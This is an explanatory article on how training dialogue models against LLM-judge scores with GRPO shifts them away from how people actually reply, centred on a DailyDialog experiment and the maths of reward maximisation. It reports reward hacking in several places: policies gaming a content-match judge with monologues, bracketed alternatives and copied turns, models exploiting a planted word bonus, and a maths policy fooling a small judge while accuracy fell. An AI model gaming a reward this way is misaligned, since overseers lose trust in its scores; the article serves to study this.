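# Why training on LLM-judge scores can move a dialogue model away from how people actually reply

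## Judge scores, rewards and the range of human replies

Some language models are built to write what a customer, a survey respondent or a friend would say in conversation, rather than what a helpful assistant would say. Researchers train them in two main ways. They can raise the probability the model gives to real human replies. Or they can have the model write its own replies, have another language model (an LLM judge) score each one, and make high-scoring replies more likely. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training on a judge's scores brought some models closer to how real people reply and moved others further away, sometimes while the scores kept rising.

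### One context, many replies

In one conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human-written conversations about everyday life, a caller reports a break-in to 911 and the dispatcher asks when it happened. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) lists other replies that would do just as well, including "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and "I will send someone right away." The three replies share almost no words and mean different things.

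Suppose a thousand dispatchers took this call. Five hundred ask about the time, 300 ask about injuries and 200 say that help is on its way. (The numbers are invented, and real dispatchers would give far more than three different replies.) These proportions, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, are the human response distribution for this context. A good imitation of dispatchers gives each reply about that often. A model that always asks about the time is a bad imitation, even though a human dispatcher could have given each of its replies. The same problem arises when imitating one individual. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that the same person in the same context could say many different things.

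Gupta and colleagues had crowd workers write four more replies, besides the recorded one, for each of 6,740 DailyDialog contexts. Raters found 92% of a sample of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, against 95% of the recorded ones, so a reply that differs from the recorded one is usually fine. Automatic scores that count the words a reply shares with one recorded reply therefore do badly. The rank correlation between human ratings and BLEU-2, a common word-overlap score, was 0.03 with one reference reply and a still poor 0.21 with five.

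Collections like this show which replies are possible, but not how often people give them. For *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) gathered five extra replies for each of about 19,000 contexts and told the writers to avoid short answers such as "Okay" or "Sure", which are presumably among the most common replies in real conversation. To estimate frequencies, researchers mostly have to use the one reply that a real person gave in each of many thousands of contexts.

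### The probability of a reply

A language model is also a distribution over replies, which is why it makes sense to compare it with people in this way. In reinforcement learning the usual name for the model in training is the policy, with the symbol π, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to reply y in context x. The model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

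$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 to "Is", 0.3 to "anyone", 0.5 to "hurt" and 0.9 to the question mark. Leaving out the token that ends the reply, the whole question has a probability of 0.027 and a natural log-probability of −3.61. Dividing by the four tokens gives a mean log-probability of −0.90. Long replies have tiny total probabilities under any model, and taking the mean makes replies of different lengths comparable.

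Exponentiating a mean log-probability converts it back to a probability. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) reports a mean of −3.56 for real DailyDialog replies under Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open assistant model. Taken per token, that is a typical probability of e^−3.56, or about 3%, for the next token the person used. After training on human replies, the mean was −1.72, or about 18%. The gap compounds with length, so a ten-token reply averaging −1.72 is roughly a hundred million times more probable than one averaging −3.56. Other papers report perplexity, which is e raised to minus the mean log-probability. Here it falls from 35 to 5.6, so the trained model's uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice among five or six equally likely options.

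This improvement came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model a context and the reply a person wrote, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of that reply. Each context has only one reply, but contexts resemble each other, so over many of them the model gets the highest average log-probability by matching the proportions in which people give each reply. In the dispatcher example, a model that matches the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets an average log-probability of −1.03 per reply. A model that puts 98% on the question about the time and 1% on each of the others gets −2.31, because half of the dispatchers gave a reply to which it had assigned only 1%.

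Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, give the general form:

$$\text{SFT loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) + H(p_{\text{data}})$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's and is zero only when the two are the same. The entropy H measures how varied the human replies are, and training does not change it. An average log-probability closer to zero is better, but it cannot reach zero as long as human replies are unpredictable. For the dispatchers, the best possible average is −1.03.

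### Training on a judge's scores

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate text. Its output can be a number, a label, a ranking or a preference between two texts (*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). For reinforcement learning, the output has to end up as a number, which serves as the reward. Experiments vary a lot in what they show the judge. It may compare the content of the policy's reply with that of the real one, try to identify which of two replies a person wrote, or rate a reply without seeing a human example.

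Many of the dialogue experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. One round of it goes like this:

1. Take a context and sample a group of G replies from the current policy. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 16 per context, Wang and colleagues 4.
2. Have the judge score every reply, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
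3. Compute each reply's advantage, meaning how far it scored above or below its own group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Update the policy so that the tokens of replies with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of replies with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule discourages large jumps. Then sample again from the updated policy.

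If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.19. The advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07, so the update pushes the policy towards the first reply and away from the last two. Because each reply is compared only with the others in its group, the update still pushes the policy towards the best of four poor replies. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives two replies with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 the same advantages as two with 0.9 and 0.1, which is a reason to leave the division out, as some later variants do.

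SFT raises the probability of the person's own words, whereas GRPO raises the probability of words the policy generated, so the person's reply affects GRPO training only if the judge uses it in scoring. If the policy never samples some kind of reply that people often give, no score can reinforce it.

Most set-ups add a brake, the KL penalty. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

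where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Say the reference model gives a reply a probability of 0.1 and the policy has raised that to 0.8. The log of the ratio is 2.08, and with β at 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, giving that reply costs the policy about 0.08 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. But the penalty measures distance from the reference model and not from people, so it holds the policy near human talk only as far as the reference model was already there.

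### Replies people like and replies people give

Whether a person would have written a reply is a separate question from whether the reply is good, and the two questions can have opposite answers. They are easy to confuse, partly because people so often use LLM judges to rate how helpful, clear or polite a reply is.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, asked 100 people to compare AI answers with human ones from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For each pair, they picked the answer that looked more human-written and the answer they would rather like or endorse. Unedited language-model answers won the first comparison in 6.7% of 134 pairs and the second in 60.4%. Both questions appeared in the same interface, so one choice may have influenced the other, though that effect would have to be large to produce so wide a gap. Forum answers are also longer and more essay-like than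 chat.

A judge can also give low scores to realistic messages. Real people send vague, curt and misspelt messages, and leave out details that everyone needs. The judge may be right that such a message is poor, but training on its score still moves the model away from how people write. Always giving the single best reply is fine if the goal is a reply that people like, but a model meant to imitate people has to reproduce the range of their replies. A simulated dispatcher that asks every caller about the time doesn't do that.

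### Who needs an imitation

Most of the demand for models that write like users comes from people who build assistants. They use such a model, called a user simulator, to play the human side of a conversation, so that they can test or train an assistant over thousands of conversations without recruiting thousands of people. An easy way to get one is to tell an existing assistant model to act as a user, but this works poorly. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o solve mathematics and programming tasks in conversation with a simulated user. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when the user was UserLM-8b, a much smaller model trained on what real users wrote to ChatGPT.

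A lower score doesn't by itself prove that UserLM-8b is more realistic, since a confused simulator would also lower the assistant's score, though Naous and colleagues did add guardrails against noise from the small model. Better evidence comes from an AI-text detector, which gave real users' opening messages an average 90% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and between 0% and 3% for those of the prompted assistants.

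Comparisons with live participants support the same conclusion. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 31 simulators and 451 people did the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were more uniform than the people, gave more information up front and pushed back less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, which is enough to change which of two agents looks better.

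Social scientists have a different use for imitation. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes work in which models answer survey questions from a sociodemographic backstory, repeat classic experiments, or stand in for a thousand people whom researchers had interviewed for two hours each. In such studies, the spread of replies is often the finding. According to *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), simulated participants' responses vary 20 to 300 times less than people's. Such a simulator may get the average opinion right, but it can't show how much people disagree.

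In companion chat, the user wants the model itself to feel like a person. *Echo-N1* (2025), for example, rewards both empathy and humanlike expression. This setting combines the two aims, because someone looking for company presumably wants replies that are natural and also kinder than the average stranger's.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Every judge score in these experiments is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy but do worse on the true objective. This is hard to rule out in advance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the policy can be any distribution over actions, a proxy is safe from reward hacking only if the proxy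 or the true reward is constant.

In over-optimisation, the proxy score and performance on the true goal improve together at first, but as training continues, performance on the true goal levels off and then declines while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that over-optimisation differs from overfitting because the model does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, and the fault lies in the proxy itself.

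A model trained to imitate people should match the distribution of human replies, and the most direct check is the log-probability it assigns to real replies it has never seen. Gandhi and colleagues tracked both this log-probability and the judge's scores on DailyDialog, and found that the scores rose while the real replies became less probable.

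## The DailyDialog experiment: scores rose while real replies became less probable

Gandhi and colleagues studied what helps a model predict the next line of a conversation. They varied the reward and whether the model wrote out its reasoning (usually called thinking) before replying. Thinking might help because predicting what someone will say involves guessing what they know and want, which the model could work out first.

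Every model in the comparison started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning on the real replies. Two others were trained on a judge's scores, one with thinking and one without. Another generated its thinking first and was then rewarded based on the log-probability of the real reply, and it did better than all the others.

### How the training worked

The 13,118 conversations in *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) come from websites where learners of English practise dialogue. They average about eight turns, with 14.6 tokens per turn, and the collectors ran an automatic spelling corrector over them. A "real reply" in this experiment is therefore a line that somebody wrote for a practice dialogue, which is tidier than speech or texting. That's a reason not to generalise the results to casual conversation. The comparison between training methods is still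 fair, because they all had the same lines as their target.

In the judge-trained versions, the policy read a conversation up to some point and sampled 16 candidates for the next turn. The judge, also Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared each candidate with the real turn. In separate calls, it scored semantic similarity (whether the candidate meant the same thing) and information completeness (whether it contained what the real turn contained). The reward was the sum of the two scores, with a maximum of 2. This content-match reward measures how much of the real reply's meaning appears in the generated one.

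The settings allowed completions of up to 1,024 tokens, about 70 times the length of an average DailyDialog turn. The trainer also ignored completions that hit this limit, so the policy received no penalty for reaching it.

### Scores, probabilities and human choices

Both judge-trained models learned to score well, reaching a reward of about 1.4 without thinking and about 1.8 with it. But the real replies became less probable than they had been before any training.

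| Model | Judge reward (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of real replies | As a probability per token | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
| After SFT | – | −1.72 | 18% | 47.25% |
| After judge training, no thinking | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| After judge training, with thinking | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |

The fall from −3.56 to −4.4 makes the real reply roughly 200,000 times less probable over a turn of average length. The thinking model fell much further, to −10.2. Qwen2.5 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, and giving every token the same probability would produce an average of −11.9. The thinking model was therefore only a little better than uniform guessing at predicting the next token of a simple English dialogue.

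The human win rates in the last column come from a small study. For each model, two annotators compared the real reply with the model's reply in 100 contexts from the validation set. They saw the two replies unlabeled and in random order, and chose the more appropriate one or declared a tie. The win rate is how often they chose the model's reply, and a perfect imitation would get 50%. A tie presumably counted as half a win, since 47.25% of the 200 verdicts is 94.5. If so, the judge-trained models never won or tied.

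With only 100 contexts, the 11-point gap between the starting model and the SFT model could be partly luck, and the SFT model's result is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The 0% win rates are much more reliable, because a model with a true win rate of 5% would have less than a 1% chance of losing all 100 contexts.

The zeros are more damning because the annotators were told to choose the more appropriate reply, although Gandhi and colleagues summarise the task as choosing the most human-like one. The forum-answer study by Zhang and colleagues showed that people can recognise a reply as machine-written and still like it better. If judge training had only made the replies too polished, the annotators could well have preferred them. They never did, so the replies were bad as well as improbable.

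### How bad replies earned high scores

Gandhi and colleagues show an example from each judge-trained model. The non-thinking model produced an implausibly long monologue full of side worries and repetition. The thinking model was excessively polite and kept affirming what the other speaker said. At other points in training, the policy asked unnecessary clarifying questions, put several alternative lines in brackets, or copied recent turns of the conversation word for word.

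The long replies more likely came from the reward than from the training algorithm. The original GRPO divides each reply's loss by its number of tokens, so a bad long reply gets a weaker correction per token than a bad short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias that may lengthen a model's responses during training. But Gandhi and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division.

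To see how, suppose the real reply makes m separate points. The generated reply covers k of them and makes n other points as well. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{k}{k+n}$$

Extra points (n) appear only in the formula for precision, which was not part of the reward, so saying more can raise completeness but can't lower it. A language model asked for a completeness score gives an overall impression instead of calculating a fraction, but this creates the same incentive to say more.

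The policy also has to write its reply without knowing what the person said. In the previous section's example, half of the dispatchers ask about the time. A policy that asks only about the time gets full marks for completeness in half of the cases and presumably close to zero in the rest, so it averages about 0.5. A policy that asks about the time and injuries and says that help is coming gets full marks in every case.

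Semantic similarity should be lower for the three-part reply, since it is a looser match for any one of the three. But to cancel the gain, average similarity would have to fall by half a point. The short reply's average similarity is only a little over a half, because that reply is wrong half the time. So the judge would have to give the three-part reply a similarity close to zero, which is unlikely for a reply that includes everything the real dispatcher said.

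The bracketed alternatives are the plainest example of this bet, and the monologue is the same bet written in full sentences. Needless questions fit too. Li and colleagues' annotators labelled 28.6% of DailyDialog turns as questions, so a reply with several questions has a fair chance of containing the right one. A question can also mention Saturday or the meeting without committing to anything about it, and a lenient judge may count the mention.

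Affirmations and copied turns need a slightly different explanation, since they add nothing new. DailyDialog conversations stay on one topic, so the next turn usually involves the same people, places and plans as the last few. Repeating these details can therefore match part of the real reply without the risk of adding a wrong one. This raises the score only if the judge gives credit for being on the right subject.

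LLM judges do make this kind of mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using an LLM judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. They then examined about 53,000 cases in which the judge gave credit that three frontier models all withheld. In 21% of these cases, the judge accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. In another 18%, it inferred a claim that the answer never made.

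The checklists in the same study mostly rewarded completeness. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. After training with a strong judge on medical questions, a panel of frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when using the checklist, but chose the original model's answers on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and relevance by 1.10. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for the cause correlational. They were also training a model to answer questions as an expert, where some thoroughness is welcome, whereas small talk calls for almost none.

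Gandhi and colleagues tried to fix the reward by filtering the generated dialogue, which stopped some of the simpler hacks, and by adding a reward based on length. Other hacks then appeared. This is expected, because a length rule limits how many words the policy can use but doesn't change what content is rewarded. "When did it happen, anyone hurt, help's coming" is eight words, well under the average DailyDialog turn, and still covers all three replies.

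### How the judge was chosen

The researchers checked their judge before using it. They began with four criteria based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation: intentionality, style, semantic similarity and information completeness. They had human ratings for 50 samples from the DailyDialog training set and tried three models as judges: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.5, which was by far the strongest of the three.

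Even Claude's scores, after extensive work on the prompts, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. The correlations for semantic similarity and completeness were above 0.5, so those two became the reward.

Dropping style removed the criterion on which a monologue, or a line with three options in brackets, would most obviously have lost points, and left nothing in the reward about how people talk. Keeping the criteria that a judge can measure seems sensible, but the evidence for dropping style was thin. With 50 samples, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value between about 0.26 and 0.68, and 0.35 is well within that range.

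Claude was too expensive for training and its provider limited the rate of requests, so the 3B Qwen model did the judging. The argument for it was that its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on both criteria, over 100 samples. People agreed moderately with Claude, in other words, and Claude agreed moderately with Qwen. This says surprisingly little about whether people agree with Qwen. For any three sets of ratings A, B and C,

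$$r_{AC} \;\geq\; r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

With both known correlations at 0.5, the lower limit for the correlation between Qwen's ratings and people's is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The true value is unlikely to be negative, since Qwen, Claude and the people were all rating the same qualities. But if Qwen's ratings matched people's only through what they shared with Claude's, the correlation would be 0.25, which is a weak signal to train on for hundreds of steps.

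The researchers also measured agreement before training had started to push the policy toward replies that the judge overrates. A judge can rank ordinary replies tolerably well and still score a monologue highly, and even a larger sample of ordinary replies wouldn't reveal this.

All of the hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would have given these particular replies lower scores. Training against Claude might still have been unsafe, because the policy was trained only against Qwen and had learned to exploit Qwen's weaknesses rather than Claude's.

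### Why thinking made it worse

Thinking raised the judge's score from 1.4 to 1.8 but greatly lowered the log-probability of real replies. The human study can't show how much worse the thinking model was, because both judge-trained models lost every comparison.

One plausible explanation is that a model that thinks finds the weak points of a reward sooner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a test of this. The experimenters trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with thinking and one without, on a reward model's scores, and planted a flaw in the reward: any response containing the word "absolutely" got a bonus of half a standard deviation. After 70 steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained the word, compared with 19% for the other model. By step 100 the second model had caught up, at 95%, so thinking mainly changed how soon the model exploited the flaw.

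Judging by their rewards, the two models had not converged in this way by the end of training on DailyDialog. Perhaps the model without thinking would have caught up with more training, or perhaps some of what earned 1.8 required planning, such as working out which points a real reply might contain and covering them all.

Thinking seems to help a policy get more of whatever is rewarded, so it isn't harmful in itself, but in the judge-trained version the reward was mostly for the wrong thing. With the ordinary reward, which had no planted bonus, people in a blind comparison on 50 prompts preferred the thinking version's responses to the other version's in 62% of pairs. The aim there was a response that people like, and the reward model was trained for roughly that. The DailyDialog version that combined thinking with a reward for the probability of real replies also improved.

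Some of the drop to −10.2 may come from how the log-probability was measured. A thinking model writes its reasoning before it replies, and the experiment measured how probable the real reply was given that reasoning. For example, a simulated dispatcher might have three possible replies. In half of its attempts, its reasoning settles on asking about the time, and in the other half, on asking about injuries. It then gives the reply it settled on with a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two with a probability of 0.01. If the real dispatcher asked about the time, the model would ask the same thing in 49.5% of attempts overall, which is a log-probability of −0.70. But measured after each piece of reasoning, the log-probability is −0.02 in half of the attempts and −4.61 in the other half, which averages −2.31.

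The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which here means that an average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(y^\star \mid x, z)\right] \;\leq\; \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi(y^\star \mid x, z)\right]$$

where z is the reasoning and y* the real reply. The measured value is therefore a lower limit on how well the thinking model predicts people, and a model that commits itself firmly in its reasoning looks worse than it is. To find out how much worse, one would have to sample many pieces of reasoning for each context and average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. This can't be the whole story, though. The version rewarded for the probability of real replies also wrote its reasoning first, and its log-probabilities were better than those of SFT. It had trained on exactly this quantity, so the comparison isn't quite fair,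 but it does show that reasoning first doesn't force the number down.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and several features of the set-up could have made the outcome worse. The most obvious is that the judge was no more capable than the policy it scored.

A maths experiment with models from the same family suggests how much trouble a small judge can cause. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems and had a judge decide whether each answer was correct. With a policy and judge of 1.5 billion parameters each, the judge's acceptance of answers to new problems rose from 78% to 99% in 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 61% to 43%. When the judge was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model used for DailyDialog, acceptance rose from 69% to 90% and accuracy stayed about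 the same, at 59%. Wang's judges had no correct answer to compare with, which makes their job harder than comparing a reply with the real one. Still, a judge this small can clearly cause scores to rise without any improvement. The DailyDialog experiment has both a weak judge and a reward that ignores extra content, and it can't separate their effects.

The KL penalty probably did little to hold the policy back. Gandhi and colleagues give its weight β as 0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix, and they report the length of training as both 1,000 and 800 steps. The tenfold discrepancy in β, which would normally be serious, may not matter much here. In four of Wang's runs, which had no KL penalty, the 3B judge was already accepting about 30% of the wrong answers it would once have rejected when the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's KL divergence from its starting point was only 5 to 7.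 A divergence of that size would lower the reward by at most 0.007 points with the smaller β and 0.07 with the larger, out of a maximum of 2.

The researchers didn't put the policy through SFT on real replies first, so even a strong penalty would only have kept it close to an ordinary assistant model. Skipping that step allows a clean comparison between two ways of training the same model, but most people wouldn't build a user simulator this way. It also meant that the 16 candidates for each context came from a model that didn't talk much like the people in DailyDialog to begin with.

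The kind of drift is also unclear, because the study reports no measure of entropy or diversity. Real replies become less probable whether a policy narrows to a few stock replies or spreads out over many strange ones. A model that opens every reply with the same reassurance and a model that rambles differently each time could both average −4.4. Sampling many replies to the same context and measuring how much they differ would have distinguished the two cases.

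Another study used a similar reward without causing the collapse. In their work on Turing rewards, Wang and colleagues trained a comparison model by rewarding replies that captured the content of the real ones. People preferred this model's replies to the real ones in 50% of comparisons on chat data and 52% on Reddit data, compared with 49% and 41% after SFT alone. The model also reasoned before replying, so combining reasoning with a content-match reward doesn't always lead to monologues.

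However, the policy was larger, at 8 billion parameters, and had first gone through SFT on real replies. The judge had 397 billion parameters and was instructed to deduct marks for content that the real reply didn't support. A separate penalty applied to replies much longer or shorter than the real one. Any of these might explain the different outcome, but nobody has tested this by removing them one at a time. Penalising extra content is the change that most directly addresses the hacks on DailyDialog, but it may not always work. On the Reddit data, GPT-5 scored notably high on a similarity measure that was supposed to penalise extraneous content. Wang and colleagues think this was probably because its wordy replies happened to cover more of the real reply's points.

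Their evaluation also relied on judge scores and human choices, while Gandhi and colleagues used log-probabilities as well. Annotators who see one generated reply at a time can spot a monologue, but they can't tell when a model gives nearly the same sensible reply every time, so such a model could still win about half of its comparisons.

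## Why maximising a score leaves the human distribution even when the judge is accurate

Some of the damage on DailyDialog came from judge error, since the small Qwen judge overrated replies that Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower. A stronger judge would reduce that error, but maximising a score would still be the wrong objective for imitating people. It pushes the policy towards the replies with the highest expected score, and a policy that gives only those replies doesn't talk the way people do, even if every score is correct.

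### Three replies and a perfect judge

Suppose that in some conversation 40% of people would give reply A, 35% reply B and 25% reply C, and that the three have no content in common. A judge compares the policy's reply with the one a real person gave. It awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and never makes a mistake. (This example and the calculations based on it are illustrations, not experimental results.)

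If people give replies A, B and C 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, a policy that copies this distribution matches the real person's reply with probability 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, which is its expected reward. A policy that gives A 98% of the time and the others 1% each has a higher expected reward, 0.398, because A is the reply most likely to match. But the expected log-probability of the real reply drops from −1.08 to −2.77.

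Now suppose the reward is completeness, and there is another reply, D, that joins A, B and C. No person would say D, but it always scores 1 because it contains the whole of the real reply, whether that was A, B or C.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Reward for matching | Reward for completeness | Expected log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | −1.08 |
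| Mostly A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.398 | 0.398 | −2.77 |
| Mostly D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |

Although the judge is right about D every time, the policy that sounds least like a person gets almost three times the reward of the policy that imitates people perfectly. The matching reward does less harm because the policy still ends up with a reply that people give.

### The best policy for a fixed score

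The example generalises. Write p(y*) for the probability that a person gives the reply y*, and r(y, y*) for the judge's score when the policy says y and the person said y*. The average score of y is then

$$s(y) = \sum_{y^\star} p(y^\star)\, r(y, y^\star)$$

and the policy's expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, s(y)$$

The expected reward is an average of fixed scores weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. In the example, moving one percentage point from B to A adds 0.0005 to the matching reward, whether A is at 40% or 97%. The expected reward is therefore highest when all of the probability is on the reply with the highest average score, or divided in any way among replies that tie for the highest.

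The human distribution can therefore be optimal only if every reply people give ties for the top score. Even then, a policy that always gives the same one of those replies scores just as well. So unless people always say the same thing, no fixed score s(y) for individual replies has the human distribution as its only optimum, however accurate the judge is.

Ties don't reliably protect variety during training either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the odds between two outcomes i and j change under idealised gradient training:

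$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i a_i - \pi_j a_j$$

Here a is the advantage, the amount by which an outcome scores above the policy's current average. If two replies score the same and above average, the more common one gains probability faster, because its advantage is multiplied by a larger probability. If all replies scored the same, the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. In a test on a grid with several equally good destinations, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, despite an entropy bonus.

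Chance can also make replies less varied. Huang and colleagues analyse a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples and gives them all the same reward. The updates average to zero, but their randomness still lowers the expected entropy, provided that entropy is a concave function along each update.

### What the KL penalty changes

Adding the KL penalty makes the objective nonlinear, and a short rearrangement gives its optimum. Moving the score inside the penalty's logarithm turns the penalised objective into

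$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of π* add up to 1. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, the best policy is π*. Each reply gets its reference probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. For any two replies, a difference in score multiplies the reference model's odds by

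$$\exp\left(\frac{s(y_1) - s(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

D's average completeness is 1 and A's is 0.4, a gap of 0.6. With β = 1, this gap multiplies the odds of D against A by about 1.8. With β = 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, it multiplies them by about 3 million. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 10²⁶, so even if D started out 10¹⁸ times less likely than A, it would end up about 10⁸ times more likely.

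Real training never gets that far. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, so D would have to emerge in stages, perhaps as A with one extra point and then another. Training also usually stops after a few hundred steps. The formula shows the direction in which training pushes the policy and how little a small β limits that push.

Maximising the score moves the model away from the human distribution even if it starts there. Suppose SFT has worked perfectly, so that the reference model equals the human distribution, and the judge rewards exact matches. The optimum then gives A a probability of 0.42 with β = 1, 0.60 with β = 0.1 and 0.994 with β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, the expected log-probability of the real reply is −5.67, although A's average score is only 0.05 higher than B's.

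Two papers draw opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse (a narrowing onto one or a few outputs), because π* gives some probability to everything the reference model could produce. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings, such as a small β, specify a target with nearly all its probability in one place, so successful optimisation produces collapse. The second conclusion is more useful for imitation, because a reply with odds of one in 10²⁶ will never appear in a conversation, even though π* gives it some probability.

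GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that when two outputs have equal rewards, the optimum keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. They consider this a defect because a good but rare solution stays rare. In a user simulator it would be desirable, as long as the reference model already produced replies in the same proportions as people do.

One can also run the formula backwards and ask which score would make π* equal to the human distribution. The answer, up to a constant, is

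$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

So the judge's score would have to measure how much more often people give a reply than the reference model does. A trained classifier can estimate this, but a similarity or quality score doesn't measure it. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a related result for training on preferences. It shows that if annotators tend to prefer whichever reply is more probable under the ideal model, adding an entropy term lets training recover that model. But this assumption fits imitation poorly, because people often prefer replies that people rarely write, as with the forum answers that Zhang and colleagues studied.

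### Evidence that training narrows replies

Programming comes fairly close to having an accurate judge, since unit tests run the code and check what it does. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward for passing all the tests. Its accuracy on coding benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 53.5%, but the typical probability per token it assigned to held-out reference solutions fell from 71% to 46%. When they started from a model that had already gone through SFT, this probability fell from 74% to 68%.

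In the same study, the reward for translation was BLEU, which compares the model's output with a reference translation and so resembles a content-match reward. BLEU rose from 0.07 to 0.18, while the cross-entropy of the reference translations (their negative mean log-probability) worsened from 1.87 to 2.45. The run that started after SFT is harder to interpret, because its cross-entropy improved from 2.65 to 2.31 but remained worse than the untrained model's. The trained models also made obvious errors, such as calling undefined functions or adding lists of languages after a translation. The wrong target can't fully explain these results, but they show that a score can rise while real text becomes less probable, even without an LLM judge.

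A model can assign lower probability to reference text without producing less varied replies. More direct evidence of narrowing comes from tasks where a model gets several attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how reinforcement learning often makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but a set of attempts less likely to include a success. We would expect this if the attempts had become more alike.

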